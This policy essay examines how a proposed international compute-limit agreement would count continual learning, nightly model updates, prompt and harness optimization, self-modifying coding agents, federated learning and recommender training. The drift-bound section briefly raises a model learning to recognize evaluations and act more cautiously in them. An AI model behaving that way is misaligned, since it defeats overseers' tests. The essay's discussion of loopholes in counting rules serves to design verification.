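In *Nested Learning*, Google researchers Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) try to build continual learning into the model's architecture. They replace an ordinary transformer's MLP layers, which stay fixed after training, with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. One block might change every 1,000 tokens, the next every 100,000 and the last every 10 million.

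The fast blocks adapt and forget quickly. When one loses knowledge, a slower block may still hold it. In some versions, the slower block also supplies the fast block's starting values, so the lost knowledge can return.

To test this, Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. For the larger model, this training takes about 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The converted models then sorted texts into categories that arrived in stages, such as 77 kinds of banking query. They were more accurate than two established continual learning methods and than unconverted models given the same extra training. A more radical version, called Hope, also replaces ordinary attention. It found a long identifier hidden in 16,000 tokens of text 24.8 percent of the time, compared with 40.8 percent for a transformer.

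Behrouz and colleagues conclude that such a model has no clear boundary between training and use. An agreement can still impose one, for example by applying the persistence test to each block. Only blocks that reset at the end of a request would be exempt, and only within the cap on computation. Inspectors would need a separate fingerprint for each block.

### A run with no end

A limit on the size of a training run assumes that the run ends, or at least that someone can say which computation belongs to it. Suppose a company updates its chatbot every night with 5 × 10^20 FLOP. If the model uses 30 billion weights per token, this is enough to train on about 2.8 billion tokens, roughly the scale of one Composer cycle. Each update is below the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, but the total reaches that threshold after 20 nights and the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP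 after 200.

These calculations leave out the computation that produced the tokens. In ordinary reinforcement learning, generating the outputs is part of the run. Here the model generates them during the day as it answers users' requests. Including that computation would raise the nightly total by a third, to about 6.7 × 10^20, and the sum would reach the two figures after 15 and 150 nights. It seems better to leave it out, because the company would have answered the requests anyway. Counting it would also make a developer's total depend on how many customers' conversations it chose to learn from, even if it trained only briefly on each.

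There are at least four ways to count the updates themselves:

| Counting rule | Approval needed | 10^23 FLOP limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each job separately | Never | Never reached |
| Model lineage since a fixed date | From night 21 | Updates end after night 200 |
| Rolling 30 days | From night 21 | Never reached |
| Rolling 365 days | From night 21 | Updates stop after night 200 and resume after a year |
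| Since last registration | Every 20 nights, to reset the count | Never reached if the company keeps re-registering |

Counting each job separately is simple, but it makes the result depend on how the company schedules its training. After five years of nightly updates, the model would have received 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP of further training, nine times the post-training limit, without ever needing approval, even though one continuous run of the same size would be illegal.

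Counting by lineage means adding up all the training that went into the current weights. This fits how capability accumulates and matches the treatment of merged models. If the company returns to the weights from night 150, the total should fall to 150 nights' worth, because the later updates no longer contribute. An update that fails its tests shouldn't count either, unless the next one builds on it.

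A lineage can pass through several companies. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the open weights of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model. The running total would have to transfer with the weights, or it would restart at zero with each new owner. A lineage can also branch. Wilf-Townsend expects that if models learn from individual users, there will be at least as many models as users. Each branch should then have its own total, since one user's updates don't improve another user's copy. Systems that combine updates from many devices into one model need a combined total.

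A rolling period limits the rate of training. With a limit of 10^23 FLOP in any 365 days, the company could run its updates on 200 nights a year forever. With a 30-day period, its total would never exceed 1.5 × 10^22, so it would only need approval. A rolling limit would be enough if the danger came from changes too rapid for inspectors to follow, but it does little about a model that becomes dangerous slowly.

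Counting from the last registration has the same weakness unless the inspectorate examines the model each time and can refuse to register it. If the company only has to submit a new fingerprint, it could reset its total every 20 nights.

It is probably best to keep two totals. The lineage total would never reset and would count toward the prohibition. The second total would restart at each registration and determine when the next examination is due.

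### Safety fixes after the limit

A lineage total can block legitimate maintenance. Suppose users discover on day 201 that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Fine-tuning it on corrections might take only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, but the lineage has no allowance left. Under a complete halt, the fix would be illegal even on the first day.

The company could always restore an earlier registered version, which isn't training. This helps if the problem arose recently, but not if it was there from the start.

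An exemption for updates with a safety purpose would be hard to apply. Training a model to recognize malware so that it can refuse to write it may also teach the model about malware. Oxford AIGI observes that the weights that make a model safe are not separate from those that make it capable.

A small fixed allowance is easier to administer. An agreement could permit 10^21 FLOP of maintenance per lineage per year, whatever its purpose, if the developer reports each update and passes a standard set of tests. That would cover about two dozen fixes of the size above and amount to 1 percent of the MIRI draft's post-training limit. The allowance still carries risk, because the adapter experiments produced large gains in mathematics with less than 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Drafters of a complete halt would have to decide whether the risk of such gains is worse than the risk of banning all repairs to models.

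### When an updated model becomes a new one

Approval usually applies to a particular model, but Oxford AIGI sees no natural point at which a continually learning model becomes a new version. The European Commission's guidelines avoid the question by treating all later development by the original provider as part of the same model. That works for paperwork, but in an agreement that requires approval of new models, one approval would cover all of that later development indefinitely.

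The opposite answer, that every weight change makes a new model, would be unworkable for systems that update often. A system that updates every five hours produces up to 1,752 checkpoints a year, each with a different fingerprint.

Oxford AIGI suggests drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation once a model has drifted too far from the version evaluators tested. Drift should be measured by behavior, since reinforcement learning can change what a model does while barely changing any weight. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests when it is registered, and that rate falls by 0.05 points a night as users push back on refusals. With a bound of 2 points, the model would need a new evaluation after 40 nights. Inspectors would have to compare each night's model with the registered version, because if they compared it only with the previous night's, they would see a change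 of 0.05 points every time and never require a new evaluation.

Drift bounds catch only changes that the tests measure. A model might become much better at cyberattacks while its refusal rate stays the same. It might also learn to recognize evaluations and behave more cautiously in them, a possibility that Oxford AIGI raises. A limit on computation since the last registration would cover some of what the tests miss, so an agreement should require a new evaluation when the model reaches either the drift bound or the computation limit.

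### Ordinary training or a standing permit

One view is that updating a deployed model is ordinary training and needs no separate category. Cursor's cycle has outputs, rewards and weight changes, like any other reinforcement learning, and its customers supply the data. If an agreement prohibits a 200-night run in a laboratory, it is hard to see why the same run should be legal because people were using the model at the time. Under a complete halt, this view would freeze every model. Most chatbot developers would lose new releases, which the halt is meant to stop anyway. Cursor would lose a working product feature, and models everywhere would slowly go out of date.

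The other view is that inspectors should approve the updating process once and then supervise it. They could not sensibly review 1,752 separate runs a year, and the MIRI draft's requirement to submit training data in advance does not work when the data will come from the next day's users. A standing permit could cap the computation per update and in total, specify the data sources and the tests before each deployment, and require a log of every update. Oxford AIGI describes something similar as continuous certification, and Wilf-Townsend expects continual learning to create pressure for continuous monitoring.

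A permit has drawbacks. Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring individual users' versions of a model could invade their privacy. It may also be unclear who should hold the permit. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes a model discriminate illegally, even though the developer took effective precautions. Under an agreement on training, the permit should belong to whoever controls the update process, because a user who only accepts or rejects suggestions can't limit the computation used for updates or test the result.

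The more basic objection is that regular tests may not detect a dangerous improvement in time. Oxford AIGI concedes that none of its suggested safeguards is fully developed. Until they are, a standing permit is reasonable under an agreement like the MIRI draft, where updates would still have to stop once the lineage total reached 10^23 FLOP. Under a complete halt, a standing permit would allow the training the parties had agreed to stop, so updates made while a model is in service should count as ordinary training beyond a small maintenance allowance.

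## Capability gained with frozen weights

A halt that stopped all weight updates would not stop systems from improving. An operator can give a frozen model more time to reason, better tools or better instructions, and can let it keep notes on what has worked. These changes affect only the stored state and the surrounding program, not the weights, so they are not training under the weight-update test.

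### Reasoning, tools and scaffolds

The simplest way to get more from a frozen model is to run it longer. It can write out more intermediate steps before answering, or attempt a problem several times. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of including at least one success, which a program that can recognize a right answer can then pick out.

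Tools help with work that models do unreliably, such as long calculations. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights on the 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. The model scored 52.9 percent by reasoning in text alone and 67.9 percent when it could also write and run Python code.

The program around a model, called a scaffold or harness, specifies how the model observes a task, uses tools, checks its work and produces an answer (*Self-Harness*, 2026). A small flaw in the harness can make a question impossible to answer. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness always made its second search by restating the question, so in 128 attempts the model never saw the article it needed.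 With an improved harness that searched for a name it had just found, the same model reached the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

### Reinforcement learning that stores its lessons as text

Written notes can take over part of the job of weight updates. Cai and colleagues, who work mainly at the Chinese company Tencent, started from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO has a model attempt the same problem several times and compares each score with the group's average:

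advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of five attempts are right, the scores are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Ordinary GRPO then changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Training-Free GRPO keeps the comparison but has the model express it in words:

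1. The model attempts each problem five times, with its current list of lessons in the prompt. The list starts out empty.
2. A program scores the attempts and sets aside any problem where all five scores are the same.
3. The model summarizes each remaining attempt and explains why some succeeded and others failed.
4. The model uses these explanations to add, delete, merge or rewrite lessons, each at most 32 words long.
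5. The next round begins with the new list and the same weights.

Three rounds on 100 mathematics problems took six hours, cost about $18 and produced 48 lessons. One lesson was to check that solutions "lie within bounded regions or segments, not on extensions". In a geometry problem about two rectangles, the model without lessons drew one rectangle on the wrong side of a line and gave a length of 106.9. With the lessons, it drew the figure correctly and found two candidates, 104 and 294. It rejected 294 because the segment was only 107 long, leaving 104, the correct answer.

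Cai and colleagues compared several versions of the method on AIME problems that were not among the 100, with Python available throughout:

| Lessons in the prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| Written by the model without any practice | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Learned without access to the correct answers | 80.7% | 68.9% |
| Learned from one attempt per problem | 80.4% | 69.3% |
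| Full method | 82.7% | 73.3% |

The practice evidently mattered, since lessons the model made up did not help. But the gain of 5.4 points is modest, equal to fewer than two extra problems out of the 30 in the 2025 competition.

The paper also notes that the result beats smaller models, with 32 billion weights, whose reinforcement learning cost $10,000 or more. This comparison is misleading because the DeepSeek model already beat them without any lessons. On the 2024 problems, reinforcement learning raised one 32-billion-weight model from 29.6 to 67.0 percent, while written lessons raised another from 29.1 to only 33.5 percent. Changing the weights improved the score far more at that size, though it was also far more expensive.

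A FLOP limit would hardly affect this method even if an agreement counted the computation as training. The run processed about 45 million tokens. The DeepSeek model uses about 37 billion of its weights per token, so the total was at most 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (4.5 × 10^7) ≈ 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, about one three-thousandth of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold.

### Searching for better prompts

Prompt search has done better against reinforcement learning in other tests. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves the prompts of a system with frozen weights. The program runs the system on a few tasks and gives a language model the transcripts, scores and any error messages. That model diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts. If the new version scores higher on the same tasks, it joins a pool of candidates for further rewriting.

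GEPA favors building on candidates that have the top score on at least one task. A prompt that solves only three problems out of ten can therefore remain in the search if no other prompt solves one of those three. If GEPA always built on the candidate with the best average, the search could get stuck refining one idea.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights:

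| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several articles (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against articles | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Protecting private data when delegating | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

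GRPO made 24,000 attempts on each task. The paper's claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer comes from the instruction-following task, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678. GEPA's average budget was 3,936 attempts, about a sixth of GRPO's. GRPO trained adapters, but full fine-tuning gave a similar result. A longer GRPO run might have narrowed the gap, since some projects use hundreds of thousands of attempts. GRPO also clearly outperformed GEPA on the AIME problems, where a better description of the task probably helps less.

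The improved prompts also work on other models. Prompts that GEPA found using the Qwen model raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 mini itself. These prompts are short enough to email, and a fingerprint of the weights would not reveal their use.

Other systems maintain longer notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) has a model attempt tasks, reflect on the results and curate the lessons in a growing playbook. Its successor, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), also searches for better ways to write and organize the notes, which range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. It reached higher accuracy on its practice tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

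### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the whole scaffold. The system started with one coding agent, built on a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picked an agent from its archive, usually a high-scoring one with few descendants. That agent read the logs of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new agent and archived it if it could still edit code.

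The best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix problems in real software, up from 20.0 percent for the first agent. The score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on a second test that covers several programming languages. The improvements included better editing tools and a step in which the agent reviews its own proposed solutions.

Two comparison systems did worse. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications. The other kept no archive and always built on the latest version. So the agents' improvements seem to have made them better at improving themselves. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a very simple agent, and part of the gain probably came from features that human engineers already knew how to add.

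Researchers have since built several successors. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one called Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. In *Self-Harness*, a model groups its failures by cause and proposes small edits to its harness, and the system keeps only the edits that pass tests.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (October 2026) directly compared harness changes with weight changes. It used Claude Opus 4.8 to improve another model, either by fine-tuning the model on Opus's solutions or by having Opus redesign the model's harness. Both methods used only Python projects. On two tests that included other programming languages, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original, but the model with the new harness did better. The best results came from alternating between harness changes and weight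 updates.

Developers can also move a gain from the harness into the weights. *Harness-Zero* (2026) trains a model to behave with a minimal harness as it did with an elaborate one. That step counts as training under the weight-update test, although designing the elaborate harness does not.

### How much training is this worth?

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common measure for such gains, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a model's training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement. They surveyed tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating data. Most gave gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

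For a model like DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a fivefold gain would be equivalent to another 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training. That is 160 times the amount the MIRI draft would allow anyone to add to an existing model.

These factors are only a rough guide, because each applies to a particular benchmark and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Some of the methods include fine-tuning, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, and would therefore count as training. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of what the original training cost.

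Kim and colleagues offer a newer measure by comparing improved harnesses with larger models. On HotpotQA, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights and an improved harness beat a 32-billion-weight version with the original harness when each had one attempt per question. If both models had trained on the same amount of text, the larger one would have needed four times as much computation, so the improved harness was equivalent to somewhat more than a fourfold increase in training computation. On the hardest questions, the larger model stayed ahead, so the harness was equivalent to less than a fourfold increase.

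### A prompt as an implicit weight change

An imaginary weight change can match a prompt's effect on a full-sized layer, as it could for the single weight of 2.18. *Learning without training* derives the form of that change.

Take an attention layer followed by an MLP layer whose first step multiplies by a matrix W. Suppose that attention passes on the list of numbers a for the current token when the prompt is missing, and a + d when it is there. We want a change ΔW that has the same effect as the prompt:

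W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a

The smallest solution is

ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / (a · a)

This is a column of numbers times a row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. For example, let W have rows (2, 1) and (0, 4), with a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With the prompt, the layer computes W × (1, 1) = (3, 4). The formula gives a ΔW with rows (1, 0) and (4, 0). Adding it to W gives rows (3, 1) and (4, 4), and multiplying the new matrix by (1, 0) also gives (3, 4).

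The basic proof assumes a simplified block. Real transformers also add each layer's input to its output, and the equivalent change then needs an extra vector, much like a steering vector. The original result covers the last token and the first block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to other tokens, later blocks and a standard rescaling step called layer normalization. The paper's experiments cover only simple linear regression, where the model must infer a straight-line relationship from examples.

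This more general result still doesn't make prompting a form of training, because the computer never calculates ΔW. Every prompt corresponds to some rank-1 change for each token, but fine-tuning can change a matrix in thousands of independent directions at once, and there is no reason to expect a matching prompt for most such changes. The result does help explain why prompts can be so effective.

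### The underinclusiveness argument

If frozen-weight gains are not training, the weight-update test is open to an argument with three premises:

1. An agreement restricts training in order to stop AI systems from becoming dangerously capable.
2. Systems can become more capable while their weights stay the same.
3. Under the weight-update test, a workload that leaves the weights the same is not training.

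It follows that an agreement built only on this test leaves some of the capability gains it was meant to prevent unrestricted.

The third premise is true by definition, and the experiments above support the second. The first fits the MIRI draft well. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that, so they use computation as a proxy. The first premise fits a temporary halt less well, because the parties might only want to stop new models and might accept existing ones, along with any capabilities people later get out of them.

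The argument is valid, but it does not show how much the gap matters. That depends largely on whether the underlying model limits how large the gains can be.

### Is there a ceiling?

There is good evidence that much of the gain consists of getting a model to do reliably what it could already do sometimes. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving each system many attempts per task and counting the tasks it solved at least once. On LawBench, a test of matching criminal charges to cases, a model with 20 billion weights and an improved harness beat a 120-billion-weight model by 16 points on the first attempt. After 64 attempts, the larger model was ahead:

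| Tasks solved at least once | Original harness | Improved harness | Stronger alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench, 64 attempts | 53% | 56% | 60% (larger model) |
| Hard HotpotQA questions, 128 attempts | 70.7% | 70.7–73.2% | 78.0% (larger model) |
| Hard AppWorld tasks, 128 attempts | 82.5% | 88.9–92.1% | 92.1% (same model, more reasoning) |

In the first two rows, the harness helped the model solve few tasks that it could not already solve given enough tries. But in AppWorld, where a model operates simulated apps, a better harness can give the model information it would otherwise never see, as in the *Blow Out* example.

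Weak models also benefit less. When Cai and colleagues gave a model with 32 billion weights written lessons for web searching, its score fell from 27.5 to 25.5 percent. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (2026) found that a harness that runs and repairs the model's code substantially helped only models with more than 1 billion weights. The underlying reason, according to *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), is that stored rules work only as well as the model can read and apply them.

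A limit on what a model can do with frozen weights is reassuring only if someone knows how high that limit is. The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent scored 20 percent, which did not show that the same model could reach 50 percent. Reliability is also a capability. An agent that completes each step of a 20-step task with probability 0.9 finishes the whole task 12 percent of the time, and at 0.99 it finishes 82 percent of the time.

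Another problem with the ceiling argument is that if making existing abilities more reliable is harmless, some of the post-training that the MIRI draft restricts is harmless too. Kim and colleagues note that some studies find the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where the trained model's lead shrinks or reverses once both models get many attempts. Other studies contradict this finding.

### Why not restrict these gains as well?

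Most frozen-weight gains are legitimate. A hospital that rewrites its chatbot's instructions after a bad answer is doing by hand what GEPA does automatically. The methods require little computation and no special chips, so many people can use them. Davidson and colleagues saw this as a reason to expect that they would be hard to govern.

A rule that covered capability gains made with frozen weights would also regulate use. To find out whether a system had improved, inspectors would need to see its prompts, memory files and scaffold code, which often contain customers' data and trade secrets. Some uses are still dangerous, however, such as writing faster code for AI chips. With GEPA, a frozen GPT-4o wrote code that used an average of 30.5 percent of an AMD AI chip's vector-processing capacity, up from 4.25 percent with simple repeated attempts.

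The MIRI clause is about how information moves through a neural network, so only a very generous reading would extend it to a scaffold's code. The GEPA paper gives a little support for applying the clause to some capability gained with frozen weights, since it counts prompts and weights together as a system's "learnable parameters".

Scher and colleagues warn that an innovation making much better use of inference would pose "a major risk to the agreement and its verification", possibly with little warning, and they see OpenAI's first reasoning models as an early sign of such a change. They still leave inference mostly unrestricted because controlling it would be more invasive. They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. They also thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable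 enough for such research to matter much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that argument is now weaker.

The draft restricts research to slow these gains. Its commentary says the ban must cover advances in inference algorithms, but the article itself lists only training methods as ways to make models more capable. The list is not exhaustive, so the inspectorate could probably add inference methods. Naming them in the article would be safer, with an exception for ordinary prompt writing and application software.

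According to the commentary, the inspectorate would also watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much better, and would propose lower training limits if necessary. If drafters expected such methods to improve models as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, they could lower the limit on any training from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP in advance. This would offset the gains in new models but not in existing ones, so the inspectorate would have to retest existing models whenever a much better harness appeared. The agreement would also need a power to restrict how people use any model that turned out to be dangerous.

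## Everyday software that updates weights

The toy model, which multiplies its input by one adjustable number, is also a simple trend line. A spreadsheet fits such a line to sales figures by finding the slope with the smallest squared error. Under the weight-update test alone, the spreadsheet trains a model every time someone adds a month of data, unless the agreement's definition of AI excludes spreadsheets. Spam filters that learn from the messages people mark as junk also update their weights, as do the models that scientists fit to their measurements.

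A rule that counts every weight update as a training run is too broad in two ways, and each needs a different fix. Phones and spam filters do very little training, so setting a minimum amount of computation would exempt them. Models that choose advertisements or videos do one narrow job but can use as much computation as a large language model. Any minimum high enough to exempt them would also exempt the models that drafters want to stop.

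### A keyboard that learns on phones

Federated learning trains one shared model on data held by many separate devices. Google introduced it in 2016 and has used it for Gboard, its Android keyboard, whose models suggest the next word and correct typing errors. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe a round of training:

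1. The server sends the current weights to several thousand phones that are charging and on an unmetered network.
2. Each phone trains its copy on what its owner has typed.
3. The phone subtracts the old weights from the new ones and sends back only the difference.
4. The server averages the differences, adds random noise so that the model does not memorize any one person's typing, and updates the shared weights.

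Suppose the shared weight is 2 and three phones train on one example each. Their copies end at 2.18, 1.98 and 2.08, so the changes are +0.18, −0.02 and +0.08. The average change is +0.08, so the shared weight becomes 2.08 if no noise is added.

An inspector who looked at each machine separately could miss the training. A phone can delete its copy after step 3, which makes its weight change look like an ephemeral update. The server runs no backward pass and only averages numbers, much as in a merge. The agreement should therefore treat the whole round as one workload.

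The Gboard models are tiny. Those in Xu and colleagues' paper have 2.4 to 6.4 million weights and trained for 430 to 3,600 rounds, with at least 6,500 phones in each round. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese model that trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. In that time, 35.5 million phones were available to the server, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 6.5 million received work but never finished it.

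Neither paper gives a total in FLOP. If a model has 10 million weights and each of 6,500 phones trains on 1,000 tokens per round, 3,000 rounds take about 6 × 10^7 × 1,000 × 6,500 × 3,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than 1/8,000 of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold.

### Models that adapt to one person

A small language model can also adapt to data on a phone or other device without sending that data elsewhere. *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) calls this "on-device learning".

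For example, a phone might hold a frozen model with 1 billion weights and train an adapter every night on 10,000 tokens of its owner's messages. At 4 FLOP per weight per token, this takes 4 × 10^13 FLOP a night, or about 1.5 × 10^16 a year. The changes to the adapter persist, so an exemption for ephemeral updates would not cover them. Under a complete halt with no minimum size, the first night's training would put the owner in breach.

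### Recommenders that never stop training

A recommendation model estimates how likely someone is to watch a video or click on an ad. Most of its weights are in embedding tables, which hold a row of learned numbers for each video, ad or user. People post new videos every minute, and a new video has no trained row until viewers have reacted to it. A recommender whose weights are frozen therefore goes out of date much faster than a frozen chatbot.

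*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that trains on customers' reactions as they come in. According to the paper, general-purpose software kept training and serving completely separate, so a model could not learn from those reactions in real time. Monolith also gives every item its own row in W and lets old rows expire. Deleting a row changes W without any optimizer step, so under the bare rule, even clearing out old videos would count as training.

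Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, works similarly. According to *OneLoc* (2025), its recommender for local businesses trains on a stream of user logs and periodically sends new weights to the servers that answer requests. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) states that Kuaishou's main recommender uses ten times as many FLOP as the model before it and handles about a quarter of requests.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao et al., 2024) describes recommenders at Meta with 1.5 trillion weights. It reports computation per year instead of per run because the training never ends. The recommenders' quality kept improving predictably as computation increased, up to roughly the amount used to train GPT-3, about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

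Meta (2025) then introduced GEM, an advertising model that passes on what it learns to the company's other ads models. Meta (2026) reports that GEM now trains on several thousand of the latest GPUs, at 20 to 25 percent of their top speed, and that its training FLOP quadrupled in 12 months. The company gives no total. A cautious estimate assumes 3,000 GPUs, each only as fast as an H100 and running at 20 percent of top speed, which gives 3,000 × 10^15 × 0.2 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At that rate, the cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in under five hours and 10^24, the draft's limit for any training, in about 19 days.

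These models will probably keep growing. *Kunlun* (2026) describes a design that Meta has deployed across its major ads models, and finds that adding computation brings diminishing but predictable gains.

### What a size floor removes

| Workload | Estimated computation | Share of 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Private phone adapter, one year | 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP | 1/670,000 |
| Gboard model, 3,000 rounds | 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP | 1/8,500 |
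| Phone training nonstop at 10^13 FLOP per second, one year | 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 1/32 |
| Recommender at GPT-3's scale, one year | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 32 times |
| GEM, 19 days | 10^24 FLOP | 100 times |

The third row deliberately overestimates a phone's computation, since no phone could run that hard for a year without overheating. Even at that rate, a phone would need about 32 years to reach 10^22 FLOP. The MIRI draft requires no approval or oversight below that figure, so it exempts personal devices without mentioning them.

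A complete halt would need its own floor. A floor of 10^18 FLOP would exempt the private adapter for more than sixty years but would narrowly fail to exempt the Gboard model. Raising it to 10^20 FLOP would exempt Gboard, but it would also exempt the adapter run that made a 7.6-billion-weight model much better at grade-school mathematics, using at most 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP. Computation alone does not separate these two cases very well, but model size does, so the halt could keep the lower floor and also exempt any model with fewer than, say, 100 million weights.

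### Floors based on hardware

Drafters could instead exempt training according to the device that performs it. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues already lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. However, its definitions could treat a network of phones as a cluster, because they count NPUs, the AI processors found in many phones, as AI chips and include chips "networked to perform workloads together", wherever the chips are.

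If a phone's NPU performs 10^13 FLOP per second, about 1,600 phones add up to 16 H100-equivalents. The 6,500 phones in one Gboard round would be a cluster of about 66 H100-equivalents, and the draft requires clusters of that size to be in facilities open to inspection. Scher and colleagues can't have intended this, because they write in their notes that the limit should be high enough that regular people don't break it. Expressly excluding consumer devices in their owners' hands would solve the problem.

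That exclusion would depend on where the training happens, which can change. In the new Gboard system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones no longer compute gradients but upload encrypted training data once, and Google's servers do all the training, on as few as 14 machines. An exemption for phones would have covered the old system but not the new one, although both produce keyboard models from people's typing. It also wouldn't cover advertising models, which train on thousands of data center GPUs.

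### Exemptions by purpose

Large recommenders need an exemption that depends on what the model can do. The agreement could cover only general-purpose models, as the European Commission defines them. A model that outputs only the probability of a click cannot generate language, images or video, so it would be exempt no matter how much computation it used. Inspectors could check the code before training began to see what type of output the model produces.

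The model's internal design would be a worse criterion for the exemption, because a recommender can work much like a language model. Zhai and colleagues train a model to predict a person's next action from the sequence of their past actions, much as a language model predicts the next token. A company could also build a recommender on top of a language model. In that case, the exemption should cover only the recommender's own weights, and the language model should stay frozen.

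Another option is to name the exempt uses. The MIRI draft lets the Coalition Technical Body authorize exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, model safety tests and anything else its Director-General considers safe. These exceptions can allow runs above 10^24 FLOP under supervision or create a presumption of approval for smaller monitored runs, but none is automatic. Advertising is not on the list, so GEM would need a decision that it is safe, which the United States or China could veto. Each government could therefore stop the other's advertising companies from training their largest models.

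The draft restricts training more than research. It permits and encourages research on specific applications that does not advance general cognitive abilities, without case-by-case authorization. Meta's engineers could probably design a better ads model freely but would need an exception to train it at full size. The draft would be more consistent if it also presumed approval for training narrow models above 10^24 FLOP, provided that inspectors have confirmed what the models output.

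There is a case for keeping some supervision, because methods developed for advertising models might also make general-purpose training more efficient. Meta doubled GEM's training efficiency partly by using less precise number formats, and it describes doing this without losing quality as an industry-wide challenge. It is unclear how much would carry over, since Meta also reports that infrastructure built for language models did not transfer directly to GEM.

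Named exemptions are weak because they describe a product rather than a model. A car company could claim an exemption for self-driving vehicles while training a general model of video and language, as long as it used the model for driving. The exemption should therefore require the finished model to be narrow, whatever its intended use.

Under a complete halt, Plan A would stop new training runs, and a recommender that has trained continuously since before the halt is arguably not new. A chatbot developer with a long-running training job could make the same argument, so if the parties want recommenders to continue, they should write an exemption for them instead of relying on it.

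### One run or ten million?

Suppose ten million phones train a shared language model with 1 billion weights. Each phone performs 10^13 FLOP per round, enough for about 1,700 tokens. A round takes 10^20 FLOP, and the total reaches 10^22 FLOP after 100 rounds, although each phone contributes only 10^15 FLOP.

If each phone counted as a separate run, nobody would have to report the project. After a million rounds, the project would have used 10^26 FLOP in total, a hundred times the draft's limit for any training, but each phone would have used only 10^19.

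It makes more sense to count the project as one run, because each round starts from shared weights that contain the results of all earlier rounds. If the phones trained private adapters and shared nothing, there would be ten million runs, since no phone's training would improve another's model. A phone that did both would contribute to two totals, one for the shared model and one for its adapter. Work that never reaches the server, such as the work of the 6.5 million phones that failed to finish, should not count toward the shared total.

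The same rule applies to organizations. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes training across devices from training across several organizations with a common goal. If ten hospitals each spend 2 × 10^21 FLOP on a shared model, each is below the monitoring threshold, but the whole run uses 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

A rule that covered only averaged weights would be too narrow. *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* describes federated distillation, in which devices exchange their models' outputs instead of weights. Each device trains its own model using the others' outputs, so the agreement should add up the computation that contributed to each model.

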